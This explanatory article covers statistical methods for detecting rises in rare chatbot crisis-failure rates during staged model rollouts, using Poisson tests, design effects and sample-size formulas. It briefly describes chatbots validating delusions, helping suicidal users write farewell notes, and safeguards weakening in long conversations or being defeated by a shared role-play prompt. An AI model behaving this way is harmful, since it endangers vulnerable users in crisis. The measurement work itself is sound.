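# Statistical power for detecting changes in rare chatbot harm rates during staged rollouts

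## What a crisis failure is and why its rate is hard to compare between models

A crisis failure is a chatbot reply that breaks the developer's safety standard in a conversation where the user shows signs of suicidal intent, self-harm, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a period of abnormally high mood and energy). Under most such standards, a chatbot would fail if it agreed with a frightened user that someone is planting thoughts in his head, helped a suicidal person write farewell notes, or answered a message about a plan to die without mentioning a helpline.

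Developers often change the model behind a chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model released seven weeks apart, on August 15 and October 3, 2025. Any such change can make crisis failures rarer or more common. A developer can try to find out which before everyone has the new model by using a staged rollout, which means giving the new model to a small share of users, checking for trouble, and raising the share step by step. At each stage, the developer randomly selects which users get the new model (the test arm) and which users of the old model serve as the comparison (the control arm). Failures accumulate over an observation window of days or weeks. The rate ratio is the test arm's failure rate divided by the control arm's, so 1 means no change and 1.5 means a 50% rise.

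For common problems, this works quickly. If 5% of users hit an error message each week, 10,000 users produce about 500 errors, and a jump to 750 is easy to detect. Crisis failures are probably at least a hundred times rarer, which accounts for most of the difficulty in comparing their rates.

### How common distress is, and how often the model fails

People discussing chatbots and suicide tend to confuse three quantities: the share of users who are in distress, the share of those users whom the model fails, and the product of the two, which is the share of all users who experience a crisis failure. A staged rollout compares this product between two models.

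Most published numbers are for the share of users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users give explicit signs in a conversation that they may be planning or intending suicide, and that 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.05% and 0.01%.

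For suicide, OpenAI counted both implicit and explicit signs in its message figure but only explicit signs in its user figure, so dividing one by the other does not show how many messages a suicidal user sends. Some users are counted in both the 0.15% and the 0.07%, so the combined share of users in crisis is between 0.15% and 0.22% (arithmetic).

OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods developed. An assessment of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations, reported by epocrates, a clinical reference service, shows how much a definition can matter. The researchers counted 0.21% of conversations as mental health related when they required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when they required only mental health content, a 23-fold difference with the same classifier and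 the same conversations. Those shares cover mental health in general, and conversations that people have made public may not resemble private ones. But the difference is far larger than the 50% rise that a developer might be trying to detect during a rollout. A developer who revised the definition of distress between two releases and then compared their rates could easily mistake the effect of the revision for a change in the model.

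OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for the October 2025 estimates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a newer count of users, more than 900 million a week, but no new prevalence figure. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still multiplied the old 0.15% by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other serious mental health concerns who turn to AI for support, cites the same share. The multiplication assumes that the share stayed the same as the number of weekly users grew from the 800 million that OpenAI's chief executive claimed around the time of the estimate. The figures also come from OpenAI itself, and Steven Adler, who led safety projects there until late 2024, has cautioned that AI companies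 are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them (quoted by Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*).

Even less is known about the share of distressed users whom the model fails. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies in suicide and self-harm conversations had become 65% less frequent in actual use, but it did not give the rate before or after the drop.

An invented service can stand in for the missing number. Suppose that 0.15% of its users are in crisis in a given week, and that 20% of those users meet at least one crisis failure. Then

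0.15% × 20% = 0.03%

of all users, or three in ten thousand, meet a failure each week. This is the baseline rate, the rate with the model now in use. Its unit is the user-week: one user active in one week, counted once however many messages that person sends. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent. **The 20% is an assumption with no measurement behind it**, and every figure that follows from it is arithmetic. If the true share were 2%, the baseline would be 0.003%, and a test would need about ten times as many users to detect the same relative rise.

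### Why test scores cannot supply the missing rate

Developers publish scores from test conversations, but these are a poor substitute for an assumed failure rate when the conversations were chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI scored its October 2025 model at 91% compliance on more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the 9% that failed by 0.15% gives 0.0135% of users a week, but this result means very little because of how OpenAI chose the conversations.

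That choice had its clearest effect on the older model's scores. On the test set for delusions, psychosis and mania, the August version scored 27% and the October version about 92%. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed, and the company states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 27% score therefore does not show that ChatGPT was failing almost three quarters of users with signs of psychosis in August.

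Anthropic, in a post on protecting the well-being of its users, gives three sets of scores for its Claude models on suicide and self-harm. One test used single messages involving clear risk. Another used longer conversations. For the last, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models, some of which those models had handled badly, and had the newer models continue from the middle. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the share of inappropriate responses:

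| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Longer conversations | 44% | 14% | 22% |
| Continuing older real conversations | 64% | 9% | 27% |

Opus 4.5 has a failure rate of 1.4%, 14% or 9%, depending on the test. The ratio between two models' failure rates also changes with the test. Opus 4.5 fails half as often as Opus 4.1 on single messages, about a third as often in longer conversations, and about a seventh as often when continuing older conversations. Sonnet 4.5 is level with Opus 4.5 on one test and fails three times as often on another. The ratio among real users depends on their mix of conversations, which none of these tests reproduces. Anthropic also ran the tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives in the consumer app, so the scores don't quite describe the product that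 people use.

Scores have since improved, but the problem remains. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, reports that about 99% of responses from OpenAI's newer models followed policy in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The remaining 1% is a share of responses in simulations, and the score doesn't contain the information needed to convert it into a share of users.

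Test sets can over-represent or under-represent crises compared with real use. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that emergencies make up 28.3% of the 1,215 synthetic conversations in MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test set of September 2026. It also reports the designers' warning that the topics do not follow their real frequency in ChatGPT. Crises hardly appear in HealthBench, an earlier set of 5,000 conversations about health of all kinds. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in it, of which 4.5% (about 15) concerned a suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about 3) psychosis. A model could get much worse at responding to psychosis without visibly changing its average score on HealthBench.

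### What random assignment does

Simulation can test every model with the same users, so a difference in the results points to the models. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an evaluation in which 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. Transluce notes that such a comparison is impossible with real people, because no two users have the same conversation.

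Random assignment is the substitute, because it tends to give both models about the same share of users in crisis. Suppose the invented service instead offers its new model to volunteers first, and 0.18% of them are in crisis in a given week, against 0.12% of everyone else. If both models fail 20% of users in crisis, the failure rate is 0.036% among volunteers and 0.024% among the others. The developer would see a rate ratio of 1.5, a 50% rise caused entirely by the difference between the groups. Comparing this month's failures with last month's has the same weakness, since the number of people in distress may shift with the season, the news, or the arrival of new kinds of users.

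Random assignment gives both arms the same expected share of users in crisis, night-time users, teenagers and any other group, including those nobody thought to measure. The arms can still differ by chance. Such differences are a serious problem when events are rare, but we can calculate their likely size.

### False alarms, missed rises and power

Put 10,000 users of the invented service in the test arm for one week. At the baseline rate of 0.03%, the expected number who meet a failure is 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3. The actual number will scatter around three. When many users each have a small and independent chance of an event, the probability of seeing exactly *k* events follows, very nearly, the Poisson distribution:

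P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

where λ is the expected number, here 3, and e is about 2.718. The formula gives a 22% chance of exactly three failures, an 8% chance of six or more, and a 5% chance of none at all.

If a developer adds a control arm of the same size and both arms use the same model, the test arm will show at least twice as many failures as the control arm in about 27% of comparisons, counting any failures against none as a doubling. A developer who halted the rollout whenever failures doubled would therefore halt it about one time in four even though the models were identical.

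A statistical test replaces that instinct with a rule whose error rates are known in advance. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the baseline is known to be 0.03% from long experience with the old model, so only the test arm's count is uncertain. The developer picks a threshold and reports a rise if the count reaches it. This is a one-sided test, meaning it detects only increases.

Two errors are possible. The count may reach the threshold although the new model is no worse, and the probability of this is the false-alarm rate. Or the model may really be worse while the count stays below the threshold, which is a missed rise. Power is the probability of avoiding that miss, in other words of reporting a rise of a stated size when it is real. Power always belongs to a particular size of rise, since a doubling is easier to catch than a 50% increase. With 10,000 users for a week, the choices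 look like this (arithmetic from the Poisson formula):

| Report a rise at | False-alarm rate | Power, 50% rise | Power, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures | 18% | 47% | 71% |
| 6 failures | 8% | 30% | 55% |
| 7 failures | 3% | 17% | 39% |

A common convention is to allow a false-alarm rate of 5% and require 80% power, and the invented service adopts both. Only the threshold of seven keeps false alarms under 5%. With it, the developer would miss a 50% rise 83% of the time and would miss a doubling more often than not. Lowering the threshold catches more real rises but also causes more false alarms, and no row of the table comes near 80% power for a 50% rise. To reach 80% power within the false-alarm limit, the developer would need to collect more failures, either by including more users or by waiting longer.

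A result of "no significant increase" from a test this small is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a model that is 50% worse would produce the same result most of the time.

### When no failures appear

An early stage of a rollout may well end with no crisis failures. How informative that result is depends on how many users the stage included.

If each user has probability *p* of meeting a failure in a week, the chance that one user avoids it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent users all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). The next step is to ask how high *p* could be before a clean week became a surprise, taking a surprise to be something with a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, which is 2.996, or near enough 3. Therefore

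*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When statisticians observe no failures among *n* users, they can use the rule of three to set an upper limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Any higher rate would produce zero failures less than 5% of the time. The limit assumes that someone would have noticed any failure, but the automated graders that label replies miss some.

For 1,000 users the limit is 0.3%, ten times the baseline of the invented service. A week without failures is nearly worthless as a check at this size, because the old model would have one 74% of the time and a model with twice the failure rate would have one 55% of the time. For 10,000 users the limit is 0.03%, the same as the baseline. A week without failures among that many users would be real evidence against a rise, but the developer can't plan on getting one, because even an unchanged model would have one only about one time in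 twenty.

These sample sizes are tiny compared with the audience that eventually receives the model. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users. If the invented service had a billion users, 300,000 people would experience a crisis failure every week at the baseline rate of 0.03%, and a 10% rise in that rate would add 30,000. In a test arm of 10,000 users, that rise would increase the expected count from 3 to 3.3 and the chance of reaching the threshold of seven from 3.4% to 5.1%.

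## Choosing what to count: replies, conversations or users

The figures for the invented service have so far counted each affected user once a week. A developer could instead count every failed reply, or every conversation that contains one, which would give very different rates for the same week of traffic. An arm might have 100,000 users who each hold four conversations and receive 20 replies a week. At the baseline, 150 of them are in crisis and 30 meet a failure. If each person in crisis has one crisis conversation, and half of the affected users meet one failed reply while the other half meet seven, there are 15 × 1 + 15 × 7 = 120 failed replies.

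| Unit | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 120 | 2,000,000 | 0.006% |
| Conversation | 30 | 400,000 | 0.0075% |
| User-week | 30 | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| Crisis conversation | 30 | 150 | 20% |

Published rates also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

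A rate per reply measures how much of the model's output is harmful. It is low mainly because most replies are about harmless topics such as recipes and homework, and it would fall if the new model split its answers into more, shorter turns. A reply can also look acceptable alone but be wrong given what the person wrote earlier. OpenAI notes, in describing its work on context in sensitive conversations, that signs of risk can be spread across messages. A rate per conversation includes that context, but it gives a two-message exchange the same weight as one that lasts for hours, and it depends on how often people open a new chat.

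The rate per user-week is the share of users who encountered at least one failure in a given week. It counts a user with seven failures the same as a user with one, and it depends on both how often people are in crisis and how well the model responds. The rate per crisis conversation measures only the model's response, so it misses any change in the number of crises.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, distinguish the randomization unit, which an experiment assigns to its arms, from the analysis unit, the level at which it computes a result. A staged rollout assigns users, so in a one-week test the user-week matches the randomization unit. Each user contributes one yes-or-no result, and results from different users are independent for most purposes. A test on replies or conversations needs a correction because one user can contribute several.

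Assigning a model to each conversation separately would not solve this, because a person in crisis would move between models from one conversation to the next. If the service carries memories across conversations, nobody could tell which model had caused a failure in a later one.

### Why seven failures from one person are not seven pieces of evidence

Failures tend to cluster within users, partly because some users are more likely to encounter them than others. For example, most users never mention suicide, but a few may do so every night. *On reporting results from randomized controlled trials with recurrent events* describes a model of similar variation among patients, in which each has an unobserved "frailty" that raises or lowers their event rate.

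One failure may also make the next more likely, a possibility that *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* raises for patients in trials. This could happen with a chatbot because the model reads its own earlier replies before writing another. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, offer an answer that goes against its safeguards. The replies after that one are probably more likely to fail too.

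The usual correction is the design effect. Suppose that every user receives *m* replies, and let ρ be the correlation between two replies to the same user. The variance of the failure rate is then larger than it would be with independent replies by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0, the factor is 1 and every reply counts in full. The factor rises to *m* when ρ is 1, so 20 replies to one user carry only as much information as a single reply. With 20 replies per user, a correlation of just 0.05 raises the factor to 1.95, so two million replies carry about as much information as one million independent replies. The formula assumes that all users receive the same number of replies with the same variability, which Deng and colleagues call unrealistic.

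For rare failures there is a calculation that uses only the affected users. Let the number of affected users follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and let *X* be the number of failures that one affected user meets. Writing E for an average, the total number of failures has mean λE[*X*] and variance λE[*X*²]. Independent failures would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The true variance is therefore larger than a test of independent replies assumes, by a factor of

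E[*X*²] / E[*X*].

In the example, E[*X*] is (1 + 7)/2 = 4 and E[*X*²] is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so the inflation is 25/4 = 6.25. The design effect for 20 replies is the same if ρ is about 0.28. The standard deviation, the typical distance of the total from its expected value of 120, is √6.25 = 2.5 times what the test assumes, or about 27 failures instead of 11. A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would show a rise in roughly a quarter of comparisons between identical models.

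The extra failures do not add information. After the correction, 120 failed replies carry about as much information as 19 independent events (120/6.25), which is fewer than the 30 affected users. A test on the total number of failed replies would therefore need 56% more users to be as precise as a test on the number of affected users. However, counting users would miss the change if a new model affected the same number of people but failed each of them more often, so the developer should also track failures per affected user.

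Internet companies have met this problem with much more common events. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, randomly divided Facebook users who had received identical treatment into groups and compared how often the groups clicked on search results. With two weeks of data, a test that treated observations as independent, with a nominal false positive rate of 5%, found a difference in nearly half of the comparisons. The error grew with time because the same people kept adding observations. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe an experiment that needed one week by the standard formula but four weeks after accounting for correlation within users.

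No developer seems to have published the corresponding figure for crisis failures. The 6.25 is an illustration, and the real inflation could be much smaller or larger.

### Following the same users for longer

A developer who cannot enlarge the test arm may run the test for longer instead. Following 100,000 users for four weeks gives up to 400,000 user-weeks, but these are not equivalent to 400,000 independent users, because someone who is suicidal this week is more likely than the average user to be suicidal next week.

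Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, give a formula for how much the extra time helps. It concerns the width of the confidence interval, the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. After *T* periods, the width is

√(1/*T* + ρ(*T* − 1)/*T*)

times what it was after one, where ρ is now the correlation between the same user's results in different periods. Squaring this shows that *n* users followed for *T* weeks are worth *nT* / (1 + (*T* − 1)ρ) independent users observed for one week. This is the design effect again, with weeks in place of replies.

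For a rare failure, ρ is very nearly the chance that a user who encounters a failure in one week also encounters one in another given week. If that chance is 10%, four weeks of data on the same 100,000 users give about as much information as 308,000 independent users observed for one week each. If it is 30%, the equivalent is about 211,000 users. If exactly the same users encounter failures every week, the last three weeks add no information.

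In 500 experiments at YouTube, running for 14 days instead of one narrowed the confidence interval by an average of 24% for daily active users and 58% for sessions with crashes. Fourteen independent samples would have narrowed both by 73%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a correlation between days of about 0.55 for daily activity and 0.11 for crashes. Crisis failures may be more like crashes, but a personal crisis can last for weeks, so their correlation could easily be higher.

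Li and Yu point out that, whatever the value of ρ, multiplying the number of users by some factor helps at least as much as multiplying the duration by the same factor. With ρ = 0.3, the interval never gets narrower than 55% of its first-week width, however long the developer waits. Drawing new users each week would avoid this limit, but it would switch people between models, which can disorient them. It would also end each person's exposure too soon for problems that build up over several weeks to appear.

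### Computing the uncertainty by user

A developer who wants to analyse replies can do so safely by adding up each user's results first. For user *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the number of failed replies and *Nᵢ* the number of all replies. The failure rate *R* is the sum of the *Sᵢ* divided by the sum of the *Nᵢ*. Let *dᵢ* = *Sᵢ* − *RNᵢ*, the number of failures that the user met beyond what the average rate predicts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in *R*, is then approximately

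√(Σ*dᵢ*²) / Σ*Nᵢ*.

In the example, a user with no failures adds almost nothing to the sum of squares, a user with one failure adds about 1, and a user with seven adds about 49. The sum is 15 + 735 = 750, so the standard error is √750 / 2,000,000, or 0.0014%. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of 0.006% runs from about 0.003% to 0.009%. Treating the replies as independent would mistakenly give a standard error of 0.0005% and an interval from about 0.005% to 0.007%.

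Statisticians at technology companies call this approach the delta method. Economists use cluster-robust standard errors, and *The Equivalence of the Delta Method and the Cluster-Robust Variance Estimator* (Deng, Lu and Qin, 2021) shows that the two methods are equivalent. Zhou and colleagues advise planning a test with inputs estimated from a past period of the same length, because the number of observations per user grows with time.

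The bootstrap over users estimates uncertainty by repeated sampling instead of a formula. A program draws users at random from each arm, with replacement, until it has as many as the arm contained, and keeps all of each user's replies. It computes the rate ratio, repeats the process several hundred times, and uses the spread of the ratios to measure uncertainty. Drawing replies instead would treat one person's seven failures as if they had happened to seven people. Bakshy and Eckles used a version that gives each user a random weight, and it brought false alarms among their identical Facebook groups back to about the intended rate.

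Neither method works well with only a handful of affected users. If an arm has three, about 5% of bootstrap samples will contain none of them. An exact Poisson calculation is safer when the numbers are this small.

Both methods also assume that users are independent. Bakshy and Eckles simulated experiments in which many users saw the same advertisements and the treatment affected some advertisements more than others. In one moderate case, a nominal 95% confidence interval calculated as if users were independent contained the true value only 87.5% of the time. A chatbot developer could have the same problem if a role-play prompt that defeats the new model's safeguards spread on social media, because a hundred users might then encounter the same failure.

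### When the new model changes the denominator

Even with correct standard errors, failures per user and failures per crisis conversation can move in opposite directions if the new model changes the number of crisis conversations. Suppose the new model is warmer than the old one, so 20% more users tell it about a crisis, and it fails 10% less often when they do. In an arm of 100,000 users, the number with a crisis conversation rises from 150 to 180, and the share of those users whom the model fails drops from 20% to 18%. The share of all users who meet a failure rises from 0.03% to 0.18% × 18% = 0.0324%. Failures per user have therefore risen by 8%, while failures per crisis conversation have fallen by 10%.

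Both figures are correct, and whether the change is good depends on why there were 30 more crisis conversations. Those users may already have been in crisis and would have kept it from the old model. If so, the number who disclose a crisis and get an acceptable reply rises from 120 to about 148, with two or three more failures. But a model that deepened people's distress, or encouraged their delusions until they reached a crisis, could produce the same numbers. The rate per crisis conversation would then improve while users came to more harm. Random assignment shows that the new model caused the additional conversations, but it can't show which explanation is right.

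A test set of fixed conversations would miss the shift. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) lists capturing changes in users' behaviour as one benefit of measuring on live traffic.

Click rates on websites have the same problem. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Microsoft moved a group of links on the MSN home page to a more visible position. Clicks on the group rose by 74%, but its click-through rate fell by 40% because the number of times the page displayed it to users rose by 200%. In another experiment, making links open in a new tab raised the home page's average loading time by 8.32%. Users no longer pressed the back button to return, which removed the quick reloads that had kept the average down. Similarly, a chatbot might calm people in mild distress before their conversations met the definition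 of a crisis. The remaining crises would be harder on average, so the failure rate per crisis conversation could rise even if no reply had become worse.

Dmitriev and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator alongside every ratio. For the invented service, that means comparing crisis conversations per user between the arms. This check also needs a fair number of users. With 150 crisis conversations in one arm and 180 in the other, the difference of 30 has a standard error of √(150 + 180), about 18, so a 20% rise is barely significant in a one-sided 5% test.

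The developer should use failures per user-week to decide whether to continue a rollout, because that rate includes failures in any crises that the new model adds. Failures per crisis conversation are more useful to the people training the model, who need to know whether it responds better once a crisis arises. Failures per conversation can guide product features such as break reminders in long sessions, and failures per reply show what share of replies a filter would have to block. If failures per user rise while failures per crisis conversation fall, someone needs to read a sample of crisis conversations from both arms before the developer decides whether to continue.

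Even the number of user-weeks can shift, because a user counts only in weeks when they are active, and a more engaging model may bring people back more often. To prevent this, the developer can fix the list of users in each arm at the start and divide by the number of users on it throughout. The developer should also check that the arms have the planned relative sizes. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that a mismatch usually means a selection bias severe enough to invalidate the experiment.

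### Why last month's rate is a poor control

The calculations so far have treated the baseline of 0.03% as known, but a developer has to estimate it from past traffic. If 30 of 100,000 users encountered a failure in one week, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.020% to 0.043% (a 95% interval from the Poisson distribution). With 100 million users, the developer would count about 30,000 affected users and could estimate the rate to within about 1% of its true value. Even then, the rate may have changed since the traffic was recorded.

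Suppose a developer compares the test arm with last month's figure, but crises have since become 10% more common among all users, perhaps because of exams or a widely reported suicide. Even if the new model were identical to the old one, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would report a rise 13% of the time with 100,000 users in the test arm, and about half the time with a million. Adding users makes the problem worse because the test gets better at detecting a change the model didn't cause. A shift in the other direction can hide a real regression. If crises became a third less common, a model that failed 50% more often in a crisis would produce the same harm rate as last month, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

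Exams and news events affect a concurrent control arm as well as the treatment arm, so their effects largely cancel out in the comparison. Li and Yu report that at YouTube, the day-to-day variation in a metric often swamps the effect an experiment is meant to measure. Changes in measurement also cancel out, provided that the developer applies the same definitions and grader to both arms. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the model from that of anything else that changed. OpenAI observed its estimated 65% reduction in undesired replies about suicide as it rolled out both additional safeguards and an improved model, so the figure does not isolate the model's contribution.

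The control arm's count also varies by chance. With arms of equal size, the variance of the difference between their counts is twice that of the test arm's count alone, so detecting a change takes about twice as many users on the new model as it would if the baseline were known exactly. Early in a rollout, most users still have the old model, so the developer can avoid much of this increase by making the control arm larger than the test arm.

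Past data can also make a concurrent comparison more precise. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) analysed software upgrades at Netflix, adjusting each device's result for its performance before the upgrade. The adjusted test needed half as many observations on average. The gain would probably be smaller for crisis failures. If the correlation between a user's past and present results is *r*, the adjustment removes a share *r*² of the variance, so halving the variance takes a correlation of about 0.7. A correlation of 0.3 would remove only 9%.

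## Calculating how many users are needed

With the user-week as the unit and a control arm running alongside the test arm, the developer can calculate how many users the test needs before it starts. Let *n* be the number of users in each arm, *p*₀ the weekly failure rate with the old model and *p*₁ the rate with the new one. The control arm should have about *np*₀ failures in a week and the test arm about *np*₁.

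Each count follows a Poisson distribution very closely, so its variance equals its mean. The variances of independent counts add up, so the difference between the two counts has a mean of *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) and a standard deviation of

*S* = √(*n*(*p*₀ + *p*₁)).

In practice the developer estimates *S* by the square root of the total number of failures. If the counts are reasonably large, the difference follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a rise when the difference exceeds 1.645*S*. It lands more than 0.842 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore lie 0.842*S* above the threshold:

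*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β) √(*n*(*p*₀ + *p*₁)).

Here α is the false-alarm rate, β is the probability of missing the rise, and the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades. McGill University's *Sample Size Rates* takes it from a 1991 manual on field trials against tropical diseases, with years of observation in place of users. The formula leaves out a correction that matters only for common events. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that detecting a halving of a 1% harm rate takes 3,679 prompts per arm. The formula here gives 3,710, and the relative difference is far smaller at a harm rate of 0.03%.

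Writing *p*₁ as *Rp*₀, where *R* is the rate ratio, and putting in (1.645 + 0.842)² = 6.18 gives a more convenient form:

*n* = 6.18 (1 + *R*) / (*p*₀ (*R* − 1)²).

For the invented service, with a baseline of 0.03%, the formula gives the following (arithmetic):

| Rise | Users per arm | Failures, control arm | Failures, test arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | 62,000 | 19 | 37 |
| 50% | 206,000 | 62 | 93 |
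| 20% | 1.13 million | 340 | 408 |
| 10% | 4.3 million | 1,298 | 1,428 |

These figures are users per arm for one week, so a test for a 50% rise involves 412,000 people in all, half of them on the new model. A test for a 10% rise would need 8.7 million.

Halving the baseline doubles the number of users needed, because *p*₀ appears once in the denominator. A developer who makes crisis failures rarer therefore also makes it harder to notice when they become more common again. Halving the rise increases the number of users even more, because the denominator contains the square of *R* − 1. Going from a 20% rise to a 10% rise multiplies the sample by 3.8, and the factor approaches four for smaller rises.

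### Counting failures instead of users

Multiplying the number of users by the failure rates gives the number of failures the test needs. Detecting a 50% rise takes about 155 failures across the two arms whatever the baseline, so a service with a tenth of the failure rate needs ten times as many users. Users who have no failure add almost no information beyond confirming that the arms are the same size. Drug-safety researchers also plan around the number of events. *Statin Induced Myopathy and Myalgia*, which drew on more than 50 million person-years of records, calculated that 20 adverse reactions among patients taking a drug would be enough to detect a rate ratio of 3.6, and 50 reactions a ratio of 2.4, under a very strict limit on false alarms.

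This suggests a simpler test, which takes the total number of failures as given and counts how many came from the test arm. If the models are equally good and the arms are equally large, each failure has a one-half chance of coming from the test arm. If the new model fails *R* times as often, the test arm's expected share of failures is *R*/(1 + *R*), which is 60% for a 50% rise. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) derives this conditional binomial test for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where engineers compare how often virtual machines are interrupted with and without a software change. If the arms differ in size, the test compares the observed share with the test arm's fraction of the users instead of one half.

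Telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one takes about

(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 153

tosses, so the developer needs about 153 failures in all. (The earlier formula gave 155 because it uses one value of *S* throughout.)

The calculation no longer depends on the baseline, which is useful because nobody has measured it. Suppose the developer recruits 206,000 users per arm on the assumption that 20% of users in crisis encounter a failure, but the real figure is 2%. The test would end with about 15 failures instead of 155. To avoid this, the developer could plan to run the test until the two arms together reach a fixed number of failures. Stopping at a fixed total does not bias the result, as long as nobody uses the split between the arms to decide when to stop.

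A concurrent control arm cancels most changes in the number of crises that affect both arms, and in this test the cancellation is exact if both arms change by the same factor. Lindon and Malek (2022) prove this in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* for software releases in which the error rate varies with traffic. They show that the probability that the next error comes from a particular arm does not depend on the shared variation.

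### When the counts are small

The formula uses the continuous normal distribution to approximate the number of failures, which is always a whole number. When there are few failures, the formula can give a badly wrong value for the power of an exact test, which calculates probabilities directly from the binomial distribution.

An exact test of equal arms with a 5% limit on false alarms cannot detect a rise from fewer than five failures in total, even if all of them are in the test arm. With identical models, four failures would all fall in the test arm one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is above the limit. Five would do so one time in 32, or 3.1%. At larger totals, the threshold is still a whole number of failures. With 153 failures, at least 88 must be in the test arm, because a threshold of 87 would push the false-alarm rate just over 5%. At 88, the false-alarm rate is 3.8% and the power to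 detect a 50% rise is 76%. The smallest total that gives 80% power is 158, with a threshold of 90.

A developer usually fixes the number of users and lets the total number of harms vary. For that case, Pandey and colleagues calculate the power of the binomial test at every possible total, weight each result by the Poisson probability of that total, and add them up. The table shows the power to detect a doubling of the baseline rate. Its last column is for the one-arm Poisson test, which assumes that the baseline is known exactly. All figures are calculated.

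| Users per arm | Failures expected, control and test | Power by the formula | Power of the exact binomial test | Its real false-alarm rate | Power if the baseline were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 and 6 | 26% | 15% | 2% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 9 and 18 | 53% | 47% | 3% | 79% |
| 62,000 | 19 and 37 | 80% | 77% | 4% | 96% |

The formula overstates power by 11 percentage points with nine expected failures, but by only three points with 56. For 80% power, the exact test requires about 66,000 users per arm to detect a doubling of the harm rate, and about 5% more users than the formula gives to detect a 50% rise. The formula is unreliable below about 50 expected failures.

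Simulation is a third way to get the power. A program draws pairs of Poisson counts with the assumed rates, applies the test to each pair, and records how often the test detects a rise. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate should fall within about one percentage point of the exact sum. Simulation is useful for including repeat failures by the same user or grader errors, which have no simple formula, but there is little reason to use it for a test this simple.

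With 10,000 users per arm, the normal test has 26% power and its overall false-alarm rate happens to be about 5%, so some developers may prefer to use it even for small counts. But developers using it would report a rise on three failures against none, and if identical models produce three failures, all three land in the test arm one time in eight. Pandey and colleagues describe the binomial test as the most powerful for comparing two Poisson rates, but strictly that is true only of a version that settles borderline results by a random draw, so that it uses the full 5%. The exact test has lower power because it avoids the random draw, which few people would want to use to decide whether to halt a rollout.

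### Stricter tests and several kinds of harm

The 6.18 in the formula depends only on the two error rates, so the cost of a stricter test is easy to calculate. For a 50% rise (arithmetic):

| Design | Users per arm | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided 5%, 80% power | 206,000 | 1 |
| Two-sided 5%, 80% power | 262,000 | 1.27 |
| One-sided 5%, 90% power | 285,000 | 1.39 |
| Two-sided 5%, 90% power | 350,000 | 1.70 |
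| Ten categories, 0.5% each, 80% power | 389,000 | 1.89 |

A two-sided test can detect both rises and falls in the harm rate, and it splits the 5% false-positive rate between them. A developer who is only deciding whether to halt a rollout does not need it, because a fall in harm is not a reason to halt. One who also hopes to announce an improvement should use a two-sided test, which requires 27% more users.

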